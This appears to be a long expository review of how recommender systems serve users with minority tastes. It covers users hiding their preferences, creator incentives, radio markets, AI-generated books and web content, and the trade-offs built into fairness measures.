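It is less clear who loses in the paper's own example. The example has three kinds of content and a minority of about 42% (the printed formula gives 58%, apparently because of a sign error). Minority users skip all mainstream content. According to the paper, they also watch niche videos they dislike, but under the stated rule they would get the niche feed without doing so. The rule also gives the niche feed to anyone who watches nothing, including more than half of majority users. By the model's formulas, minority users therefore end up better off overall than majority users. The example shows that a minority may have to hide its tastes, but not that it always ends up worse off.

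### What TikTok users report

To find out whether people think this way, Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2022 and January 2023. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. Some watched more of what they wanted to see again, and others used likes, follows or similar feedback.

Much of this behaviour is harmless, since someone who likes a video because she wants more of the same gives the platform accurate information about her tastes. The answers about a hypothetical private mode are closer to the behaviour in the model. Nine respondents said they would use it to watch things they currently avoid because they don't want them clogging their feed, and ten said they would use it to watch things they don't want the platform to associate with them.

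The survey also asked what people would watch if they wanted to see less make-up content. Most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of respondents cited traditional gender associations to explain their choices in such scenarios, and about 20% cited other stereotypes. People who expect an algorithm to rely on stereotypes may therefore act more stereotypically to get what they want.

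These are self-reports from a small sample that was older than TikTok's typical audience. The survey didn't compare people with rare tastes to people with common ones, so it can't show that minority users hide more.

Interview studies describe similar habits. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) deliberately changed how long they stayed on a post to signal their preferences. *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm* reports interviews with 16 LGBTQ+ users about how they personalized their TikTok feeds. Such interviews can explain why people do this but not how common it is.

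### An experiment with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people change their clicks when they learn how an algorithm works. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose all the songs at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

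The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

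People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs per session, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. People told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered.

This is good evidence that people adapt to what they know about an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent their tastes. Using the like button more because it counts for more is a sensible way to communicate. Some participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. If they had cared only about their own recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those who expected to receive recommendations than to those who didn't, but its effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Cen and colleagues reply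 that participants told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than those told nothing, even though their instructions never mentioned ratings.

Afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting to algorithms in everyday life. ChatGPT classified the answers ten times, and this share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

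Some of the comments match the model closely. One person avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, so that similar artists wouldn't fill their feed. Another wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. But the researchers didn't know anyone's true tastes and didn't compare mainstream with niche listeners, so the experiment doesn't show whether niche listeners hide their tastes more.

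### Three remedies and their costs

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes a platform could make. The table shows how each would change a user's expected total over both phases in the 80/20 video example, starting from the point where users already protect their feeds.

| Remedy | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the minority as 40% of users | +0.5 | −0.09 |
| Ignore mainstream viewing | −5.3 | +0.01 |
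| Replace the mainstream video in the learning phase with a second niche one | +0.6 | −0.8 |

**Over-representing the minority.** A platform can act as if the minority were larger, for instance by copying minority users' records in the training data. In the example, users who watch both videos would then get the niche feed, so minority users would no longer need to avoid the mainstream video. But the 9% of majority users who like both videos would have to skip the niche one to avoid a feed they mostly dislike, which shifts some of the hiding to the majority. The remedy also needs data that reflects users' real tastes. If every minority user already avoids mainstream videos, the copied records will show the same behavior.

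**Ignoring universally liked content.** The platform can promise that watching certain popular content won't affect recommendations, which Haupt and colleagues call an automatic incognito mode. Minority users could then enjoy that content freely if they believed the promise, but the platform would learn less about its users. In the example, a click on the niche video is by itself enough to make a user only 67% likely to belong to the minority. This is below the 73% needed for a niche feed, so everyone gets the mainstream one. Each minority user gains 0.7 in the learning phase and loses 6 afterwards. The loss would be smaller if the learning phase included more niche videos, or if both groups liked the ignored content about equally, since honest reactions to it would then reveal little. Fourteen of the TikTok respondents said they wouldn't change their behaviour in a private mode because they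 didn't want worse personalisation.

During the learning phase, the platform can show content that people like more or content that better separates the groups. Using content that does both has no downside, but there is usually a trade-off, because the platform learns little about users from content that nearly everyone likes. If it shows two niche videos, minority users have no occasion to hide their mainstream tastes, but majority users see almost nothing they like. In the example, this lowers average welfare.

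A platform that knew its users' true tastes and accounted for how they hide them would do at least as well as one that treated clicks as true preferences. But those tastes are hard to learn from distorted data. Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as likes and follows, because users can provide it without giving up anything they want to watch. But likes changed a great deal in the music experiment, and some of the TikTok respondents said they gave likes to videos they didn't enjoy. Explicit feedback may be easier for users to give but no more honest than clicks.

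### When hiding helps the platform too

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about strategic users. In its example, a platform sorts people into those who click only on horror films, those who click only on comedies, and those who click on both. The platform earns 1 for every click, while the user gains 1 from clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 from clicking on one she dislikes.

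Suppose a catalogue has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the platform classifies her as liking both kinds and recommends an even mixture, and she clicks on half of the recommendations. If she ignores the two comedies, the platform recommends almost only horror films and she clicks on 80% of them, so both she and the platform are better off.

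She is doing much the same thing as the minority user who hides her mainstream tastes. The papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different comparisons. Cen and colleagues compare hiding with honest clicking under the same imperfect system. By that standard, hiding also helped in the video example, where it raised a minority user's total from 13.7 to 16.6. Haupt and colleagues focus on what the minority user still gives up and how her behaviour affects the rest of her group. The horror example has only one user, so her behaviour can't affect a group.

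Cen and colleagues do find that hidden tastes cause problems for the platform when it wants to change its algorithm. Suppose the platform considers showing fewer films that it classes as toxic, and these include most of the horror films this user likes. It would predict a fall in clicks, because in its data she never clicks on comedies. But she might start clicking on comedies to get a different feed, and clicks could rise. Even a more detailed set of user types can lower the platform's payoff, if it removes the pattern of clicks that got her the feed she wanted.

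They recommend designing systems that give users no reason to hide their mainstream tastes, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback. A user with one feed for horror and another for comedy wouldn't have to give up either. Several participants in the music experiment already did something similar by keeping more than one account.

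## Creators who produce for the largest group

A separate feed for horror films is useful only if people make enough horror films to fill it. Most of the models so far treat the catalogue as fixed and predict which items a recommender will pick from it. But creators choose what to make partly based on who will watch. If they earn more from larger audiences, many will produce for the largest group, and even a recommender with complete information about everyone's tastes would have little to show a minority. Users can deliberately boost a niche item, as in the campaigns that Fedorova and colleagues studied, but only if someone has made it.

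### Radio stations and their listeners

Radio had this problem long before recommenders did. A station costs the same to run however many people tune in, so it needs a minimum audience to survive. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) asked whether listeners benefit from living near people who share their tastes, and whether they also benefit from living near people with different tastes. The data covered nearly 6,000 stations in 246 American radio markets in 1997. Waldfogel measured listening as the share of people who had the radio on for at least five minutes in an average quarter of an hour.

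Black and white listeners chose very different stations. (The study counts everyone who isn't Black as white.) Formats with mostly Black audiences drew 61% of Black listeners but about 3% of white listeners. The average market had 24.5 commercial stations, and 1.9 of them used one of these formats.

The table shows what Waldfogel's estimates imply for 100,000 extra residents of either group, with standard errors in brackets. The listening figures come from the 100 markets with separate data on Black listeners, where the average Black population was 190,000.

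| | 100,000 more white residents | 100,000 more Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| White-targeted stations | +0.46 (0.08) | −1.28 (0.41) |
| Black-targeted stations | −0.06 (0.02) | +0.69 (0.11) |
| Share of white residents listening, in percentage points | +0.04 (0.02) | −0.06 (0.09) |
| Share of Black residents listening, in percentage points | +0.00 (0.03) | +0.27 (0.15) |

Each group gets more stations where it is larger, and neither group listens noticeably more when the other grows. The evidence is much stronger for stations than for listening. The estimate for Black listening is imprecise, and the data are barely compatible with no effect.

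When a growing Black population attracts stations of its own, white-targeted stations lose Black listeners and some close. In markets with one Black-targeted station, 63% of Black listeners still chose other stations, compared with 37% in markets with four or more. White listeners listen almost as much as before because they still have many stations.

Total listening is a poor measure of how well stations suit their listeners. In the two markets without a Black-targeted station, 17.3% of Black residents were listening at a given time, against 18.4% in markets with four or more. People mostly listened to whatever was available, so this measure has the same weakness as a count of clicks. Waldfogel concludes that white-targeted stations don't affect Black listening, but one of the paper's estimates suggests that each extra white-targeted station raised it by 0.19 percentage points, compared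 with 0.78 for each Black-targeted one.

A minority can have fewer stations without being treated badly, because a station for a small group costs as much as one for a large group. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) illustrate this in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* with an example in which the majority has 1,000 members and the minority has 500. Each product costs 100 to supply and earns 1 per customer. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second attracts another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Products for the same group split its customers equally.

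| Products for the group | Majority: new customers | Majority: customers per product | Minority: new customers | Minority: customers per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | 187.5 | 62.5 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 145.8 | 31.3 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 117.2 | 15.6 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 96.9 | 7.8 | 48.4 |

Firms enter as long as they can cover their costs, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. The majority's fourth product earns 117, but only 31 of its customers are new, and the rest come from the other three. A second product for the minority would cost the same and bring in 62.5 new customers, but it would earn slightly less than it cost. Firms therefore spend too much on the majority, even if everyone counts equally.

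In 2005, Berry and colleagues applied this reasoning to 127 radio markets. A planner would choose the mix of stations they found only if the planner valued a white listener two to three times as much as a Black one. In the model, this imbalance comes from fixed costs and from stations competing for the same listeners, not from anyone's prejudice.

### When leaving the crowd pays

An online creator faces a similar choice. Suppose 800 majority users and 200 minority users watch only content made for their own group, and creators who serve the same group split its users equally. At first, all the creators produce for the majority.

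| Creators serving the majority | Audience of each | Audience after switching, if the recommender finds every minority user | Audience after switching, if it finds 30% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 267 | 200 | 60 |
| 10 | 80 | 200 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 200 | 60 |

With three creators, nobody gains by switching to the minority. With ten, the first to switch more than doubles their audience, provided the recommender can find the minority users. A second creator then also gains by switching, which leaves eight serving the majority and two serving the minority, and each creator has 100 viewers. Crowding can therefore correct itself, although minority users still have only two creators to choose from, compared with eight for majority users.

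If the recommender finds only 30% of minority users, a creator benefits from switching to niche content when there are twenty creators, but not when there are ten. Poor recommendations can discourage creators from serving an audience they can't reach. Without niche content, the recommender can't learn who would want it, so its recommendations stay poor.

Costs can prevent the switch altogether. If a creator needs 250 viewers to make the work worthwhile, the majority supports three creators and the minority none, even with perfect recommendations.

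The example also assumes that all content is equally good. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform funded by advertising, where a larger audience motivates creators to work harder. Quality is ability multiplied by effort, and creators put in no more effort than their audience is worth to them. If that worth is proportional to the audience's size, a creator with a tenth of the audience needs ten times the ability to reach the same quality. Niche categories therefore need more able creators to be worth including. The ability required rises when the platform can't observe creators' abilities or how much viewers value quality, and some categories may disappear entirely.

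In this model, the platform sometimes shows people content that isn't worth their time, because the exposure encourages its creator to make something better. The most capable creators may even get viewers from outside their category. A user with niche tastes could therefore receive mainstream videos she doesn't want, even though the platform has accurate information about her preferences.

### Paying creators to serve neglected users

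Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, study creators who don't know where the neglected users are. Each creator tries a small random change to their content and keeps it if their reward doesn't fall. One simulation has five creators and five users, with one user at the centre of a map of tastes and the others around the edge. The users would be served best if each creator chose a different one. Instead, two creators settled on the central user, two others each settled on a user at the edge, and the fifth hovered between the remaining two users, serving neither well. Creators stayed at the centre because a small step away lost them more reward than it gained. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, creators moved out to the neglected users.

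A larger simulation has 2,000 users in ten groups, with 1,000, 500, 200, 100, 100, 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 members. All 200 creators start with content close to the tastes of the largest group. For each user, the platform finds the 20 creators whose content matches best and shows the work of one of them, favouring closer matches. A creator's reward depends on how many users see the content and how much they like it.

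Yao and colleagues propose that the platform give more weight to groups that are doing badly:

1. Sort users into clusters by taste and give every cluster a weight of 1.
2. Use the weights to adjust creators' rewards or their chances of reaching each cluster.
3. Let creators respond for a few rounds, then measure each cluster's average utility, $\bar\pi$.
4. Multiply each cluster's weight by $e^{-\alpha\bar\pi}$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment.
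5. Rescale the weights so that they average 1, keep them between 0.2 and 5, and return to step 2.

Suppose two clusters have utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After one update, their weights are 0.90 and 1.10. If creators still haven't responded after five updates, the weights are 0.54 and 1.46, so a view from the neglected cluster earns a creator nearly three times as much as an equally satisfying view from the other. The weights depend only on how well a cluster's members are doing, not on the cluster's size.

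The researchers tested three ways of applying the weights.

| Method | Effect of a high weight | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reweighting | Creators earn more for serving the group | Small groups gained and large ones lost slightly |
| Soft truncation | The choice among the 20 best matches becomes more random | Average welfare rose, but groups became more unequal |
| Hard truncation | More than 20 creators can reach the group | Every group gained |

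Without any intervention, larger groups generally had higher utility, and average welfare soon stopped rising. With each of the three methods, average welfare also levelled off at first, but it rose again once the weights had grown large enough to draw creators away. Hard truncation produced the largest average gain and reward reweighting the smallest.

The set-up makes it fairly easy for everyone to gain. A user's welfare depends on how well a single item suits them, and 200 creators are enough for each of the ten groups to have 20. The largest group doesn't need most of the creators who start near it, so they can leave with little harm to its users. Hard truncation may also help large groups directly, because a low weight can cut their pool of creators from 20 to as few as four, which removes the poorer matches.

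In a second simulation, based on 1,578 MovieLens users, all three methods again raised average welfare, but the neglected groups weren't always small. The simulation had only 20 creators, so hard truncation could offer a group fewer than the usual 20 but never more. Its gains in this simulation therefore can't have come from giving neglected groups access to more creators.

When each creator adds something, more niche production does leave some majority users worse off. In the example from Berry and colleagues, if a platform pays 0.85 per majority customer and 1.07 per minority customer, the majority's fourth product no longer covers its costs, while a second product for the minority just does. About 31 majority users lose the only product they wanted, and about 62 minority users gain one. The platform's total payments fall from 594 to 572.

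### A three-week test on short videos

Yao and colleagues tested hard truncation on a large short-video platform for three weeks. They set up two separate groups, each with 3% of the platform's users and 3% of its creators, and applied the method to only one. Users saw videos only from creators in their own group, so creators who responded to the new system could not change what the comparison group saw.

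The method applied only to new videos. Normally, the platform considered a new video for a user only if it was among the 1% most relevant to them. In the test, it relaxed this limit for groups with high weights, up to the top 90% for the groups with the highest weights. The researchers defined hundreds of groups by country, gender and activity, and measured utility by likes per view. The table divides the groups by size, so that each row covers about a quarter of the traffic.

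| User groups, from largest to smallest | Likes per view | Views of new videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +0.43% | +2.64% |
| 6–20 | +1.40% | +0.62% |
| 21–74 | +0.75% | +1.42% |
| 75 and above | +1.36% | +0.11% |
| All | +1.13% | +0.76% |

Users also watched 0.71% more topics on average. Likes per view rose about three times as much for the smallest groups as for the largest, although the gains don't rise steadily as groups get smaller. No row shows a loss, so the experiment found no harm to the majority at this scale.

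It is less clear that creators changed what they made. The number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower than in the comparison world in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third. Yao and colleagues infer that many creators produced more content for niche groups, but these figures don't measure what kinds of video creators made. Showing existing videos to different people could explain the rise in likes. The researchers also say that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

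The weights also depended on how a group's like rate had changed compared with the previous two days, so a group that the platform had served badly for years, with a steady like rate, wouldn't have stood out. And since the groups weren't defined by taste, the test can't show whether people with a shared minority interest benefited.

Better personalisation can encourage production without any special reward, though perhaps not for the smallest audiences. Aridor and colleagues conclude from the Netflix experiment that investing in moderately popular titles becomes more worthwhile as algorithms improve. Little changed for the most niche titles, partly because, in the researchers' model, too few users would rank such a title first. Studios would therefore have gained little new reason to make one.

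### Cheap content for small audiences

Generative AI could remove the cost that keeps niche content from being made. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that people would happily consume a vast range of specialised content whose audiences have always been too small to justify making it.

Suppose that, in the example from Berry and colleagues, AI cuts the cost of a product from 100 to 10 without lowering its quality. The majority would then get 49 products and the minority 24. The number of minority customers would nearly double, from 125 to almost 250, while the number of majority customers would rise only from 469 to almost 500. But each product would earn little more than 10, so producers whose costs were still 100 would have to stop.

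Crowding is already visible in the book market. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Readers used these books less than others. The additional releases still increased the number of books with a modest readership, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers only modestly. NBER's summary of an earlier version, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), reports that the improvement was clear only outside the top 100 new books in each category and month. Books for smaller audiences would fall outside the top 100, but so would weak books on popular subjects.

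Other writers seem to be losing income. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. Those with more than a quarter of their text detected as AI made up 20% of the books and 12% of sales. Among books with no detected AI text, early revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This fits the example's prediction, but the comparison is observational and other changes in the market could have contributed. Across creative goods more broadly, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that generative AI increased variety and quality while crowding out work made without it.

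AI-generated text has also spread unevenly across languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that AI had written or edited text on 33% of English-only web pages by August 2026, compared with 17% of pages without any English. The gap had more than doubled since January 2025. One might expect the opposite if low costs mainly led people to produce more for underserved audiences. But the non-English category combines very large languages with very small ones, and a page's language is a poor guide to how specialised its subject is. AI text was also most common on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses and local organisations.

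None of these studies follows a group of readers with a shared minority taste, so they can't show whether such readers now find more they like. Even if the content exists, a recommender still has to match it to them. In the example with cheap production, 24 products share about 250 minority customers. That is roughly ten each, while a single product used to have 125, so a collaborative filter would have about a twelfth as much evidence about each product.

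## Judging and correcting the trade between groups

A platform can serve a minority badly without treating it unfairly. Sharing a service means compromising with other people, and someone with rare tastes will often get less from it than someone with common ones. The loss is easier to call unfair when the platform could have prevented it without making other users worse off. Otherwise, whether it is unfair depends on how much those users' losses should count.

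### Three ways to choose one item

Suppose again that the platform has to show the whole 80/20 population the same item. It could score the options by their average utility, or look only at how the worse-off group fares. A compromise between the two is Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a geometric mean weighted by group size:

$$N(x)=\prod_g u_g(x)^{p_g}.$$

| Score | A | B | C |
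|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Utility of the worse-off group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Nash welfare | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The average favours A, and the other two scores favour C.

Maximising the average means treating a gain as equally important whoever receives it. The best objection is that the minority user gets nothing in return for her loss. It doesn't help her that four other people are each 0.2 better off with A than with C.

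The strength of this objection depends on whether the same people always lose. Suppose the service covers many kinds of content, and each user is in the minority for a fifth of them. Choosing A every time would then give every user 0.82 on average, while choosing C would give them 0.78. In that case, occasional bad recommendations are part of sharing a service, and everyone is better off accepting them. But if the same fifth of users is in the minority for everything, they get 0.1 every time, with no good recommendations for other content to make up for it.

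Putting the worst-off first expresses the view that nobody should have to do very badly so that others can do slightly better. The philosopher John Rawls defended a rule of this kind for the basic institutions of a society, where much more is at stake than in film recommendations. If the platform can choose at random, the rule favours showing C with probability 7/8 and B with probability 1/8, which gives both groups an expected utility of 0.725. Compared with always showing C, each minority user gains 0.025 and each majority user loses 0.075. With four majority users for every minority user, the majority loses 12 units of utility for every unit the minority gains.

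The rule also ignores the size of each group. It would favour C over A even if the minority were one user in a million, so nearly a million people would each lose 0.2 for one person to gain 0.6. In a large audience, somebody nearly always dislikes what everyone else likes, and the rule would base its choice on that person's preferences. Distributionally robust optimisation limits this problem by protecting only groups above a chosen size.

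Philosophers often raise a different objection, levelling down, against rules that value equality for its own sake. Suppose the catalogue also had an item D, worth 0.6 to everyone. A rule that considered only equality would choose D because it closes the gap between the groups, even though both would be better off with C. The worst-off rule would choose C, which gives the worse-off group 0.7 instead of 0.6. A platform that tries to equalise its error rates may level down in this way.

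Nash welfare weighs gains and losses in proportion to each user's utility. Moving from A to C reduces a majority user's utility by a fifth and multiplies a minority user's by seven. Group size still matters, but less than it does for the average. C has higher Nash welfare than A once the minority exceeds about 10% of users, compared with 25% for the average. If the platform can choose at random, Nash welfare is highest when it shows A about 13% of the time and C otherwise, which departs from C in the opposite direction to the worst-off rule.

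The weakness of Nash welfare is that it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which nobody knows how to measure. If A were worth exactly 0 to the minority, even one minority user would bring its Nash welfare down to 0, which amounts to a veto. If every user instead got 2 more units of utility from the rest of the service, A would again have the higher score, at 2.79 against 2.78.

### Losses that nobody else has to pay for

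These disagreements matter much less when the platform can tell the groups apart. Giving each group its favourite takes nothing from the majority and beats showing everyone the same item on all three scores. A platform that could do this and still showed everyone A could not defend its choice as serving the majority. Replacing A with C, by contrast, takes something from four users to help a fifth, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the platform should do that.

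*Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) comes close to a direct test. It reports a randomised trial in which an education app began to personalise its story recommendations, after previously recommending the same stories to all users. Users counted as niche if more than half of their previous choices were niche content. Personalisation raised niche users' use by 0.334 on the trial's scale (standard error 0.089). The estimate for everyone else was 0.044, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among heavy users, the estimates were 0.508 for niche users and −0.023 for the rest.

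The users whom the common list served worst gained a great deal, and there is no clear sign that anyone else lost. The trial's results may understate the gain, because users had to search past the top of the list to find niche stories before the trial began, and anyone with unusual tastes who hadn't done so would count as a mainstream user.

Personalisation usually has drawbacks. To learn people's tastes, the platform has to make some bad recommendations and collect a good deal of data. Personalisation can also drive creators away, as *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, shows with an example from Google Research. Five users prefer one creator and three prefer another, and a creator with fewer than four users quits. If everyone gets their favourite, the second creator leaves, and the three users have to make do with the first. The platform could prevent this by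 sending the second creator one of the five users who likes both almost equally.

Suppose this user gets 0.60 from the first creator and 0.55 from the second, while the three others would each fall from 0.9 to 0.3 if the second creator left. Sending this user to the second creator to keep that creator on the platform takes 0.05 from him and saves each of the others 0.6. The average, the worst-off rule and Nash welfare all favour doing so. Someone who thinks a service owes each user its best recommendation could still object, especially as the platform is unlikely to ask the user first. The platform could avoid the objection by paying the second creator to stay, but it would then bear the cost itself.

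Choosing the most flexible users also gives people a reason to seem inflexible. Farastu and colleagues made this argument in 2022 about rules that protect creators, and it matches the behaviour of users who skip videos they would enjoy in order to protect their feeds.

### Whose losses the platform measures

A platform can't correct a gap it hasn't measured, and the gap it finds depends on how it groups its users. Companies and researchers often compare demographic groups. Suppose half of the 80/20 population are women, and a fifth of each gender has the minority taste. If everyone gets A, women and men both average 0.82, so a comparison by gender shows no gap, even though the gap between the two taste groups is 0.9.

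Dividing users by taste is difficult because researchers don't agree on what makes a taste unusual. In *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023) compared four existing definitions on a set of film ratings. One, for example, measures how much a user's history overlaps with other people's, and another measures how close it is to the average history. Two of the definitions placed most people near the middle of the scale. Of the other two, one placed many people at the mainstream end and the other placed many at the outlier end, so the same person could be mainstream by one definition and an outlier by another.

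Li and colleagues therefore used the recommender's own errors to identify the users who needed help. They trained a model, measured its ranking accuracy for each user on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained it again with more weight on the users it had served worst. At the strongest setting, the worst-served user counted 80 times as much as the best-served. The table shows how retraining changed accuracy on four datasets.

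| Dataset | Worst-served fifth | Best-served fifth | All users | Fifth with the least typical histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | +3.9% | −1.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Beer | +3.0% | −2.5% | −2.5% | −2.9% |
| Digital music | +5.5% | −5.2% | +0.1% | +0.2% |
| Musical instruments | +4.5% | −2.9% | +0.1% | +0.2% |

On three of the four datasets, accuracy improved for the worst-served users without falling overall, but the gap between them and the best-served users remained large. On the film data, accuracy for the worst-served fifth rose from 0.33 to 0.34, while accuracy for the best-served fifth stayed above 0.73. On the music data, the gap narrowed more because accuracy fell for the best-served users (by 0.027) than because it rose for the worst-served (by 0.013).

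The last column matters most for users with minority preferences. A model can serve users badly because it has too little data about them, even if their tastes are common. When Li and colleagues grouped users by how unusual their histories were, the method helped the least typical fifth on the film data, did almost nothing for them on the two shopping datasets, and made them worse off on the beer data.

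Some of the gain in the second column may also be a statistical artefact. The researchers sorted users by their test scores under the original model, and people whose scores were low partly by chance would tend to do better under any other model. To measure a model's accuracy for a single user, Li and colleagues recommend at least four recorded choices each for training, tuning and testing, which rules out anyone with fewer than twelve.

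### Fairness scores that reward bad service

Another approach ignores groups and checks whether the system treats similar individuals similarly. Many scores have been proposed for this, but Rampisela (2025) finds in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers often haven't worked out which recommendations would get the best or worst score.

In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested existing fairness scores by giving every user relevant recommendations, then switching another tenth of users to irrelevant ones at each step. A measure of unequal service should be highest when half of the users are badly served, and fall back once everyone is. The standard deviation of accuracy across users behaved this way. The Gini coefficient kept rising as quality fell, and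 a score that compares the items similar users receive barely moved.

The researchers propose a score of their own, pairwise user unfairness (PUF). It takes every pair of users, finds the difference in how accurate their recommendations are, and gives the difference more weight if their past choices are similar:

$$\mathrm{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'}\mathrm{sim}(u,u')\,\bigl|S(u)-S(u')\bigr|.$$

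Here $m$ is the number of users, $S$ is the accuracy of a user's recommendations, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two users. Both $S$ and $\mathrm{sim}$ range from 0 to 1. Lower scores mean more equal treatment. PUF passed the check.

The choice of measure can change which system looks fairest. Across four datasets and seven recommenders, PUF and the score based on similar items never rated the same recommender fairest.

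PUF can still miss harm to a minority. If majority and minority users have no past choices in common, their similarity is 0, so PUF ignores the gap between them. If everyone is shown A, users within each group are equally well served, and PUF is 0, a perfect score. Rampisela and colleagues intend this, since they argue that dissimilar users can't expect similar treatment. The standard deviation would be 0.36, reflecting the gap.

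Both scores are also perfect when everyone's recommendations are useless. On one set of film ratings, the least accurate of the seven recommenders had the best PUF score. About 11% of its recommendations were relevant, compared with 15% for the most accurate. A gap between users therefore means little unless the platform also reports how well each group is doing and how well it could do. With A, for example, the minority gets 0.1 when the catalogue contains something worth 0.9 to it.

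### The price of fairness to creators

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg use a comparison of this kind in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (NeurIPS 2024). They divide each user's utility by what that user would get from their best match, and what each item earns by what it would earn if the platform showed it to everybody. In their model, a recommendation gives the user and the item the same gain, as when a click benefits both.

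The platform then tries to help the worst-off user without neglecting any item. If $U_i$ and $I_j$ are these ratios for user $i$ and item $j$, it chooses the recommendation probabilities $\rho$ that solve

$$\max_{\rho}\ \min_i U_i(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_j I_j(\rho)\ \ge\ \gamma\, I^*_{\min}.$$

$I^*_{\min}$ is the best possible outcome for the worst-off item, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of this that the platform guarantees. With $\gamma=0$, every user gets their favourite. The price of fairness to items is the share of utility that the worst-off user loses when $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

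Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two groups of users with exactly opposite tastes, the loss is smallest when the groups are equal in size and grows as one becomes dominant. With two items, for example, each group might value its favourite at 0.9 and the other item at 0.1.

| Majority's share of users | How often majority users see the minority's favourite | Price of fairness to items |
|---|---|---|
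| 50% | Never | 0% |
| 80% | 22% of the time | 19% |
| 95% | 40% of the time | 36% |

Giving everyone their favourite serves both items well when the groups are equal in size, but when the minority is small, its favourite item gets too small an audience. To be fair to that item, the platform has to show it to majority users who don't want it. This doesn't directly help minority users, who were already getting their favourite. Fairness to niche items therefore protects the people who make them, and helps minority users only if those people would otherwise stop making them.

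New users can do especially badly. Suppose three items are worth 1, 0.2 and 0.1 to one group and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 to the other. The platform doesn't know which group a new user belongs to, so it averages the two and estimates 0.55, 0.2 and 0.55. The middle item is nobody's favourite, but fairness to items requires the platform to show it to someone. An established user who sees it instead of their favourite loses 0.8, while a new user appears to lose only 0.35. The platform therefore shows it to the new user, who actually loses 0.8 too. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without fairness to items, the platform's ignorance need not reduce the worst-off user's utility by more than half, but with it the loss can be arbitrarily close to all of their utility.

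They tested both results with a prototype recommender for arXiv, an online archive of research papers. It covered 14,307 computer science papers from 2020 and 20,512 authors, and estimated an author's interest in a paper from how similar its text was to the author's earlier work. When the prototype gave people their best matches, over 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being recommended to anyone.

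In samples of 500 authors and 200 papers, the platform could guarantee items up to about 90% of the best possible minimum with little loss to the worst-off user. The loss rose steeply beyond that, and it was larger when all the authors in a sample came from the same research cluster. Greenwood and colleagues therefore suggest applying such guarantees to the whole population instead of to each specialised community separately.

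The experiment didn't confirm the worst case for new users. When the researchers hid the histories of a tenth of the authors, the worst-served authors did very badly even without a guarantee for items, and adding one made little difference. The missing histories were a bigger problem than the guarantee. The test is limited because each author got only one recommendation and what people write about is an imperfect guide to what they want to read.

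### What engineers have time for

Companies could calculate many of these quantities, but few engineers have much time to do so. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who built recommenders at seven large technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year. All 11 said they spent at most 10% of their time on fairness. Keeping the system running came first, and managers didn't treat unfairness as an emergency.

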